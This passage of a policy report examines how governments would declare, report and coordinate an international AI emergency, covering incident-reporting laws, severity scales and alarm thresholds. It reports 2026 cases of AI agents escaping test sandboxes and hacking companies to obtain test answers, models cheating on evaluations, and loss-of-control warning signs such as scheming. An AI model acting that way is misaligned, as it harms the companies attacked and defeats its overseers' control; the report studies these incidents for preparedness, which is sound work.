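# Responding to an International AI Emergency: Who Declares It, Who Informs the Public and How Governments Stay in Contact

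## What an AI emergency is and what response plans leave out

An AI emergency is a crisis that routine procedures cannot contain and in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a known or suspected cause. Governments have written a good deal of law to stop AI systems from doing harm, but they have settled much less about what officials should do in the first hours after harm begins, particularly if it begins in several countries at once. Most proposals for AI emergencies borrow from public health, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, which faced the same problem earlier.

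Who has to act depends on the scale of the event. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A *national emergency* is an event that routine measures can't handle but one government still can, using its own powers and resources. An *international AI emergency* is an extraordinary event, with AI as a known or suspected cause, that threatens severe harm across borders and is more than one country can handle.

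Most incidents stay far below that last level. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes several from the summer of 2026. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki. That incident crossed a border, since OpenAI is an American company, but the harm was far from severe or widespread enough to overwhelm a country.

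Three more terms describe how a response starts. A *declaration* is a formal statement by an authorised person or body that an emergency exists, and it may activate powers, funding or duties. On 17 May 2026, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a public health emergency of international concern. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that such a declaration marks a disease as extraordinary, likely to spread between countries and in need of international cooperation. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to take a given decision. The Director-General holds one for health emergencies, but nobody holds the equivalent for AI. A *trigger* is a condition agreed in advance that requires or permits a step up in the response. For example, two central banks could agree that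 they must call each other if card payments fail in both their countries within the same hour.

Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, wants governments to settle who can make decisions and what will trigger action before a crisis, subject to democratic accountability. It reasons that authority in a crisis tends to gather temporarily in a few officials, regulators or technical experts. Decisions come quickly if others accept that authority as legitimate, but responses fragment or stall if they contest it.

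### Truby's argument

In December 2025, TIME published the best-known short statement of the problem, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, by Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the National University of Singapore. Truby asks whose job it is to declare that an AI incident has become an international emergency, who should address the public while false messages spread, and who keeps governments in touch if someone has compromised their normal lines of communication.

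Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. The event must threaten severe harm in more than one country, and it must be one that "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". The last condition is ambiguous because Truby does not say whose capacity counts, and a failure that overwhelms a small state might be manageable for a large one.

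He insists that the definition also cover cases where people only suspect AI, or where AI is one of several plausible causes. The early signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and investigators might not establish AI's role until much later, if ever. A definition that required proof would therefore be useless during the hours when governments need it. The drawback of the broader definition is that some alarms will turn out to have had nothing to do with AI.

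Truby's proposed playbook has five parts:

1. Common triggers and a basic severity scale (numbered levels of seriousness), with criteria for when a suspicion of AI involvement is credible.
2. A global coordinator, whom he would place within the United Nations, able to convene technical experts, police and disaster specialists quickly.
3. Compatible incident reporting systems, so that countries and companies can exchange the essentials in minutes.
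4. Crisis communication over authenticated analogue channels such as radio, so that recipients can check who sent a message.
5. A list of continuity and containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or running critical infrastructure by hand.

Truby does not think this requires a new agency. He argues that health regulations, nuclear accident treaties, telecommunications agreements and cybercrime conventions already contain most of the components, and that governments need to agree how and when to use them for AI. The essay is an opinion piece and gives only an outline. It does not define severity levels or name a particular office for the coordinator.

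Before Truby's essay, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and prepare for urgent national security threats involving AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Truby's essay focuses more on diplomacy and public communication between countries.

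### What existing rules and plans cover

Prevention acts on an AI system, or on the people who build and use it, before anything goes wrong. Developers test models, regulators set conditions and auditors check compliance. Response starts once harm is under way, and much of it is deciding who does what. Truby counts three measures as prevention: the European Union's AI Act, the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Hiroshima process, an agreement among the seven large economies of the G7.

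California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, argues that "reporting is not response". An agency that receives a report learns of the incident, but the report doesn't settle what the agency may do next or whom it should contact abroad. The Future Society adds that the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

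Cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators come closer, since they keep step-by-step procedures for intrusions, outages and system failures. Engineers can follow these procedures to isolate a server and restore a network, but the procedures will not help a minister decide whether to ask a foreign government to restrain an AI company on its territory, or what to tell the public when nobody knows the cause.

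AI developers have plans too. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reviews the safety policies that leading developers publish and finds that they contain triggers. When a model reaches a set level of capability, the company must strengthen its safeguards or hold back its release. But each trigger applies within one company and covers one category of hazard. Mengesha gives examples that fall between the categories, such as a cyberattack that spreads into a laboratory's biosafety controls, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and then fails to improve itself, so that nobody can say how dangerous the situation is. In a crisis, the companies, cloud providers and agencies involved would be having critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason.

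### Why preparedness attracts little money

Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this gap has a structural cause. Preparedness is a public good, so many people share the benefit while a few bear the cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shared alert system costs 10 million and would save each of three countries 6 million in expected losses. Together they would save 18 million, which is more than the system costs. But any country that paid for it alone would lose 4 million, and each does best if the other two pay.

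The incentives are worse for companies, which profit from speed and market share, while the gains from resilience go mostly to everyone else. A written trigger also takes away discretion that managers may want later, when negotiating with a regulator or racing a competitor. Somebody also has to maintain the indicators that would set off an alarm, and Mengesha warns that without steady funding, monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Badly set triggers can raise false alarms, which erode credibility, or miss real emergencies, which lets the harm grow.

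Uncertainty makes all of this harder, and nobody knows where the thresholds for an AI catastrophe lie. Mengesha draws on a laboratory experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Even people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes gave less because they expected less from the others.

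Mengesha argues from incentives and gives no figures for what governments spend on preparing for AI failures. His argument applies less well to domestic plans, because a government that protects its own hospitals keeps most of the benefit and so has decent reasons to pay for one. A government's incentive to prepare is weakest for measures that help other countries as much as its own, such as shared triggers and communication lines between governments, and Truby finds that these are missing.

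Mengesha thinks prevention still does the most to reduce the worst risks, and he does not want to move effort away from it. But he argues that even prevention that works about 99% of the time will let some failures through, and that additional effort may do more good if it goes into response. He proposes that a public authority keep a registry of "if-then" plans filed by AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies. For each of a set of scenarios, they would state the threshold that would make them act, the action they would take and the resources behind it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act as declared. Mengesha concedes that some organisations would file impressive plans they had neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

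### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent precedent for the speed of such a crisis is a faulty software update that did not involve AI. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, sent a routine update to customers' Windows computers. One file in the update contained bad data, which a bug in the company's own checking tool had let through. When the security software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

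CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the damage was worldwide. The disruption began in Australia and moved quickly through Asia, Europe and the Americas, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update chaos explained* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The damage was still extensive because CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that run critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, by Humphreys, Tang and colleagues, lists airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services among those affected. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) adds interruptions to critical hospital care.

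Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes after 78 minutes, but restoring the machines that had already gone down took longer. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that most customers could reboot and let a safe version install itself, while others had to delete the bad file by hand on each machine. A day later, Microsoft still had hundreds of engineers helping customers restore their services.

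During the first hours, people outside the company could not easily tell what was wrong. A separate fault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, caused trouble at about the same time, and the two looked like one event, which is partly why the Congressional Research Service treats them together. Many people feared an attack. Fortune's *Cybersecurity firm at heart of massive IT outage* (2024), an Associated Press story, led with the company's assurance that it was not a cyberattack. The story is timestamped 12:07 UTC, almost eight hours after the update went out. It would also have been reasonable to suspect AI, because CrowdStrike's software includes AI models that detect threats, and only the company's engineers could say that the faulty file belonged to a different component.

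This emergency was relatively easy to diagnose because a single company had caused it and knew what it had just changed. The company also had every reason to admit its mistake and reverse the change. If an AI agent acted across many customers' systems, there might be no single file to withdraw, and its developer might not understand what the agent had done.

### Whether AI needs a plan of its own

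A sceptic can accept everything so far and still see no need for an AI emergency plan. A card payment failure is the same problem whatever caused it. Central banks plan for financial crises, cyber agencies for intrusions and health ministries for epidemics, and it is not obvious that any of them should act differently because the cause is AI.

Research on financial stability gives this view some support. In *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and two officials of the European Systemic Risk Board examine how AI affects five familiar sources of financial trouble: liquidity mismatches, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes and leverage. They find that AI mostly amplifies these dangers, though it could also create new ones. They mostly propose adjusting tools that regulators already have, such as capital requirements, trading halts and central bank lending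 facilities.

The same analysis offers a partial reply, because it shows that a few AI providers serve many firms and one provider can become a single point of failure for all of them. Such a failure could also extend beyond finance. If one supplier's model went wrong in banks, hospitals and ambulance dispatch at the same time, the finance ministry, the health ministry and the cyber agency would each follow its own plan, and none of those plans would specify who leads. Existing plans sort emergencies by type, but officials may not know the type at the start.

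An AI emergency is also difficult to contain. A bank can switch to a backup supplier under its continuity plan, but it can't make a foreign company slow or shut down a model that thousands of other organisations depend on. Chatham House lists model shutdown protocols and rapid patching among the tools governments would need in a crisis, and somebody needs the authority to order their use.

Existing plans already cover most of the work, and restoring payments, for example, should stay with the people who do it now. But the plans lack a way to connect these separate responses when AI may be the common cause, which could be added as an annex. Truby asks governments to "stitch together what already exists". Chatham House similarly suggests that international organisations prepare AI-specific additions to current frameworks, which they could use without waiting for a treaty.

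A more serious criticism of Truby comes from the opposite direction. The finance blog Naked Capitalism reprinted the column by Cecchetti and Lumsdaine with an introduction complaining that TIME's piece "bizarrely depicts the real risk as panic", when the graver risk is a breakdown that engineers cannot repair readily, or at all. Truby writes that the technical playbook for patching servers and restoring networks is not what is missing. He is correct about a fault like CrowdStrike's, but it is far from clear that a tested technical playbook exists for an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control. His second TIME essay deals with an AI more capable than any human team escaping human control, and in it he calls for shutdown measures alongside the diplomacy, according to the summary by the Centre for International Law, NUS, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*.

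### The payments scenario: hour 0

In an invented example, card payments stop working in three countries one weekday morning. In each country, bank engineers search their own systems for the fault, as they would in any outage, and the central bank and the national cyber agency start their usual procedures. Nobody has mentioned AI, so neither Truby's definition nor any AI incident rule applies yet. Officials in each country believe the problem is domestic because they haven't heard from the other two.

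## Noticing an incident and judging how serious it is

A warning about an AI system usually starts with someone who sees something odd and can't tell what it means. To be useful, the warning must reach an official who can order a response, and it normally passes through four kinds of organisation on the way. The developer built the model and can read its logs. The operator, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the model in its work and is likely to see the damage first. The regulator receives reports from many companies and may notice that two reports match. The crisis centre is a government office that can alert ministers and call in other agencies at any hour.

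The developer and the affected organisations each see only part of an AI incident. A developer may know that its agent has left the environment meant to contain it, without knowing what the agent is doing elsewhere. A bank may see its payments fail without knowing that an AI agent changed anything.

### Warnings that stalled in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of a warning that stayed with the developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the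 answers to the test. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. The public learned that the agent was OpenAI's on 21 July, when the company came forward.

OpenAI had its first warning about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company acknowledged in its technical report that it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

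Other warnings were just as slow. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that the company took too long to reveal it. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a security test, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

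The Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information, but the same delay would be harmful if an agent were working inside a payment system. The staff who notice such behaviour also have an understandable reason to hesitate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Engineers who see misbehaviour every week will tend to treat the next case as more of the same, and they will usually be right.

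The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven more specific warning signs, including scheming (covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to behave), deception, and manipulation of the people who operate the system. The developer would see almost all of these long before anyone else. The institute also expects loss of control to build up gradually (*Q&A*, 2026), so there may be no single moment that clearly warrants a phone call.

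Other emergencies would first be noticed elsewhere. Besides loss of control, Wasil and colleagues plan for a foreign actor stealing a powerful model and for users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. A company's security team might discover the theft, but police or a health agency might be the first to find evidence of the weapon. A crisis centre that waits to hear from AI developers would miss the weapon.

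### Reporting duties in late 2026

Lawmakers have tried to obtain these warnings by requiring companies to report incidents. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since adopted mandates too.

The table sets out four of the main rules. The entries for the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are based on the legal texts, using *Article 73* of the EU act and the copy of SB 53 published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The entries for the EU code of practice and New York's RAISE Act are based on two articles, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. "Frontier" developers are companies that train the largest models.

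| Rule | Who reports what | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies since 2 August 2026, but most rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or later |
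| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models report similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but it spells out a legal duty that the EU can now enforce |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
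| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules on those systems shortly before they were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed part as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the test for what counts as high-risk, so it is hard to see who would have to file an Article 73 report before December 2027.

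For now the code of practice matters more. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is optional, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. Counting the deadline from reasonable belief is an improvement for emergencies, because the developer can't delay reporting until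 it has proof.

The definition of a reportable incident is a bigger weakness than the deadlines. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, doubt that any of the three state laws obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. All three laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

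Each part of that last definition is debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it isn't clear that they hid anything. The test was designed to draw out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. And one break-in with little financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. A company would have to investigate before it knew whether it had to file a report, even though the report is meant to start an investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report theft of a model or loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with any unexpected event that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

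The EU's definitions may be somewhat wider. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the same incident was reportable in the EU, but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Constantin is less sure that EU rules cover the model OpenAI blamed. In November 2026, four months after the disclosure, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

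### Why a deadline of days cannot serve a crisis of hours

CrowdStrike's faulty update did its damage worldwide in 78 minutes. Suppose all the rules above apply to the supplier in the invented payments scenario, and it realises at hour 2 that its AI agent may be responsible. The EU's two-day limit would run out at hour 50, New York's 72 hours at hour 74, and California's 15 days at hour 362, more than two weeks after the cards stopped working.

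The recipient of a report also needs time to act. Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, although it must notify the Commission immediately. California's Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to pass a report to the federal government, and must "strongly consider" trade secrets and national security if it does. The report can be very short. SB 53 requires four items, none of which would help an engineer in another country disconnect a system: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI lists the same four for New York.

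Reporting rules can also split the evidence between authorities. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office receives the reports when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it, as Orrick explains. If the payments supplier had built its agent on another company's model, any reports would go to national authorities instead. Three authorities could each receive one report and assume the fault was local.

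The main purpose of these laws is to let regulators learn from events and spot patterns, so this limitation does not make them failures. Arnold and Llerena favour relaxed deadlines for most incidents, so that engineers can repair the damage before writing a report. Where quick reporting would interfere with repairs, they suggest sending a simple notice at once and the details later. Article 73 already permits an incomplete first report.

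Other EU laws set shorter deadlines. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must send a first notification of a major IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers of connected products have had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. In the payments scenario, the banks' notifications would probably reach a regulator well before any report from an AI developer, but they would describe an IT failure.

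In a crisis, the first report needs to be more like a phone call than a form. Someone who suspected an incident would call before confirming it and say what had failed, which supplier or model might be responsible and whether anyone could switch it off. The written report could follow within the usual deadline. Crisis centres would receive many more calls, most of them false alarms, and would need a way to sort them.

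### The missing threshold for an emergency response

In a July 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues looked for such a way of sorting loss-of-control incidents and did not find one. They examined how to detect, escalate (pass up to people with more authority) and contain an incident, and concluded that "there are no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. They also found no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks.

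Researchers don't agree which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, so nobody knows exactly what a threshold should measure. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can download and modify an open model without oversight, which makes early detection harder. According to the study, containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential but may not be enough.

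Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write and practise escalation protocols, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting, protect employees who raise concerns, and track computing resources better. They also call for better benchmarks, stronger protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and closer coordination between countries.

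There is still no shared definition of loss of control, and the choice of definition affects when an alarm would sound. RAND's definition requires only that human oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fits RAND's definition but not the stricter one, because OpenAI regained control. The broader definition seems better for an alarm, because by the time anyone can be sure that control can't be regained, the best moment to contain the system has probably passed.

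Developers' frameworks have changed since 2025, partly because laws now require some of their contents. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Illinois will also require incident response protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU code requires companies to specify who inside the firm oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. Companies must also give those people enough staff, money and information. Some companies went further on their own, including Google DeepMind, which extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or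 shut them down.

These additions make it easier to find the responsible person inside a company, but they do much less to settle when that person must call a government. Most thresholds in the frameworks still concern what a model can do, while a crisis centre needs thresholds for events. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building capability thresholds and pre-planned safeguards into the first two phases of the four-phase emergency system that China already uses for disasters and epidemics. That would help with preparation and early warning, but a model below every capability threshold could still stop card payments in three countries.

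In 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models a day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and it later delayed a new model, according to ABC News. With a published threshold, outsiders would have known in advance what would lead to such a pause. The nearest legal equivalent is the 24-hour rule in California and Illinois, which a payments failure would probably not trigger unless it put lives at risk.

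### How a severity scale works

Cybersecurity agencies rank incidents on a severity scale. The US government published its six-level Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016, alongside a presidential directive on cyber incidents, so that federal agencies would describe severity in the same terms.

| Level | Name | General definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event |
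| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one of these |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
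| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or people's lives |

The government treats an incident at level 3 or above as "significant", and agencies can then form a joint group to coordinate the response. An analyst therefore doesn't have to persuade each agency separately that the incident is serious. The wording leaves a good deal to judgement, since two analysts could easily disagree on whether an effect is "demonstrable" or "significant". The US cyber agency, CISA, also uses a scoring system that turns answers to set questions into a number from 0 to 100, which makes the grades more consistent.

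The schema mostly measures expected harm, and much of it would carry over to AI. A card failure in three countries would probably reach level 3 for its effect on public confidence alone. The schema fits AI badly where it grades what an attacker has done so far and what the attacker intends, from causing a nuisance to causing physical destruction. OpenAI's agents broke into a company to get the answers to a test. Because their goal was trivial, a grade based on intent would have understated the danger.

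An AI incident scale should record the suspected cause and how confident officials are about it. "AI suspected" and "AI confirmed" call for different actions, and responders should be able to move from one to the other without changing the grade for harm. For instance, a crisis centre could rate AI involvement as "no evidence", "plausible", "probable" or "confirmed". At "plausible", it might only ask the developer to preserve its logs and keep an engineer available.

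Speed of spread matters because the grade describes the harm at one moment. An incident that stays at 1,000 shops is less urgent than one that affects 100 and doubles every ten minutes. At that rate, the smaller incident would pass 1,000 shops within 40 minutes and 6,000 within the hour. AI agents can quickly copy actions across many customers, so the scale should account for how large an incident will be when help arrives.

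The scale should also record whether anyone can withdraw the model. A developer can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, if it is willing to. Nobody can withdraw an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an agent that has copied itself elsewhere would be similarly hard to withdraw. Even a successful withdrawal may not undo the damage. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty software update in 2024, many computers that had already crashed still had to be repaired by hand.

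The level should measure only harm, with the other three judgements attached to it. Combining all four into one number could give the same score to a fast-spreading incident with mild effects and a contained one with deaths, though they need different responses. A simple rule could link the judgements to the level, such as treating an incident as one level higher if it is spreading fast and nobody can withdraw the model. The nuclear industry has its own event scale, from 0 to 7, but it was designed mainly to explain events to the public.

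### Common reports from different countries

A scale is of limited use across borders if each country records different facts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has done the most to fix this. In 2024 it published shared definitions that separate an AI incident, where harm has happened, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Their most serious category, an "AI disaster", disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources, which is close to Truby's idea of an emergency.

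In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the date, the type and severity of the harm, the system involved and who was harmed. If two regulators fill in the same fields, software can identify reports that list the same supplier. The European Commission sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with this framework and with the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers incidents from news reports.

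The framework lets each country decide who must report and how fast, so its value in an emergency depends on someone else collecting the facts in time. A monitor that relies on the news can't warn a government before journalists know. Still, the mandatory fields are a sensible starting point for the short first call, since a version already exists for countries to agree on.

### When to raise the alarm

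Even with good reports and a clear severity scale, an official will often not know what is happening when deciding whether to raise the alarm. Raising the alarm here means alerting the crisis centre and foreign counterparts and asking the supplier to suspend the suspect system. A country's emergency powers determine whether anyone can force the supplier to comply.

The decision requires comparing two possible mistakes, raising a false alarm and waiting too long in a real emergency. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, including wasted staff time and needlessly suspended services. Let *B* be the net benefit of a timely alarm in a real emergency, meaning the damage it prevents minus the losses from responding. Both *F* and *B* are measured relative to waiting.

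If the official raises the alarm, there is a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *F*. The alarm is worth raising if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *B*) > *F*, and dividing by *F* + *B* gives the rule:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

If missing an emergency would do far more harm than a false alarm, even a small chance of an emergency is enough reason for the official to raise the alarm.

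### The payments scenario: hour 2

In the invented example, engineers at one bank find at hour 2 that an outside supplier's AI agent made the last change to their payment system. The supplier's customers include banks in the other two countries. Officials at the central bank put the chance of a real emergency at 30%. They estimate that a false alarm would cost 50 million and that a timely alarm in a real emergency would have a net benefit of 950 million.

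The threshold is 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%, and the officials' figure of 30% is well above it. The expected gain from raising the alarm is 0.30 × 950 million minus 0.70 × 50 million, which is 285 million minus 35 million, or 250 million. All of these inputs are guesses, but they don't need to be exact. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting would be the better choice only if a false alarm cost more than about 407 million.

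The supplier might decide differently given the same 30% probability. Suppose it would bear the whole 50 million cost of a false alarm but gain only 20 million from a timely one, because most of the benefit goes to banks and shoppers. Its threshold would be 50 / 70, or about 71%, so at 30% it would stay silent. This example illustrates Mengesha's point about incentives and is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company whose product is under suspicion.

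The rule works less well when officials use it repeatedly. If they raised the alarm every time the chance was just over 5%, about nineteen alarms in twenty would be false, and banks would start to ignore them. This is known as alarm fatigue. Each false alarm would then do further harm by making the next real one less effective.

Suppose each false alarm lowers by ten percentage points the chance that banks act on the next real alarm, and that the next real alarm would also be worth 950 million. Each false alarm then costs an extra 95 million, so *F* rises from 50 million to 145 million. The threshold rises to 145 / 1,095, or about 13%, and the expected gain at 30% falls to 183.5 million. If the only choice is between a full alarm and waiting, the officials should still raise the alarm.

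The officials may do better with an intermediate alert, which would call in specialists, privately warn the other two central banks and get the supplier ready to suspend its agent. Suppose an unnecessary alert costs 5 million and causes no alert fatigue, since few people hear of it. In a real emergency, it might secure 700 million of the benefit, because preparations would already be in place if the officials later moved to a full alarm. With a 30% chance of a real emergency, the alert's expected gain is 0.30 × 700 million minus 0.70 × 5 million, or 206.5 million.

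The full alarm is still better without alarm fatigue, at 250 million, but with fatigue the alert is better, at 206.5 million to 183.5 million. In that case, officials should issue the alert first and raise the full alarm once the chance of a real emergency passes about 36%, where the two options have equal value. A scale with only "alarm" and "no alarm" would not give them this option.

These three central banks have had no recent false alarms, so the duty officer at one of them raises the full alarm and calls the other two. All three now know the failure isn't confined to one country. The supplier asks who has the authority to make it switch off an agent that hundreds of other customers use, and the duty officer doesn't know.

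## Who can declare an emergency within a country, and what powers follow

Whether anyone can make the supplier switch off its agent depends on the country, and usually on two separate kinds of law. Emergency statutes let a president, minister or council declare an emergency, while other laws let officials give orders to a company. A declaration may bring money and coordination but no power over an AI developer. A government can also cut off a model without declaring an emergency, as the United States did in June 2026.

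| | Who declares | Legal test | What follows for an AI developer or data centre | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, under the National Emergencies Act | None in the Act, but each power it activates has its own test | Powers in other statutes, mostly over foreign transactions; no general power to switch off a model | Courts; Congress, by a resolution the president can veto |
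| United Kingdom | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, an urgent need, and doubt that existing law will do | Almost any order Parliament itself could make, within the UK | Parliament within seven days; courts |
| European Union | Member states, under their own laws; the EU can only activate crisis coordination | Varies by country | Coordination at EU level; separately, the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model under the AI Act | National courts; the EU Court of Justice for Commission decisions |
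| China | Local governments or the State Council (the central government), depending on severity | Severity grades under the Emergency Response Law | Broad control measures, including limits on network communications | Higher authorities; courts in some cases |

### The United States

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts. A declaration activates powers in other statutes, which the president must name, and has no effect on a company until those powers are used. Presidents most often choose the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets them block transactions, but only in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. That test would be hard to meet if an American company's AI agent broke American payment systems. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*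 points to another obstacle: the statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers.

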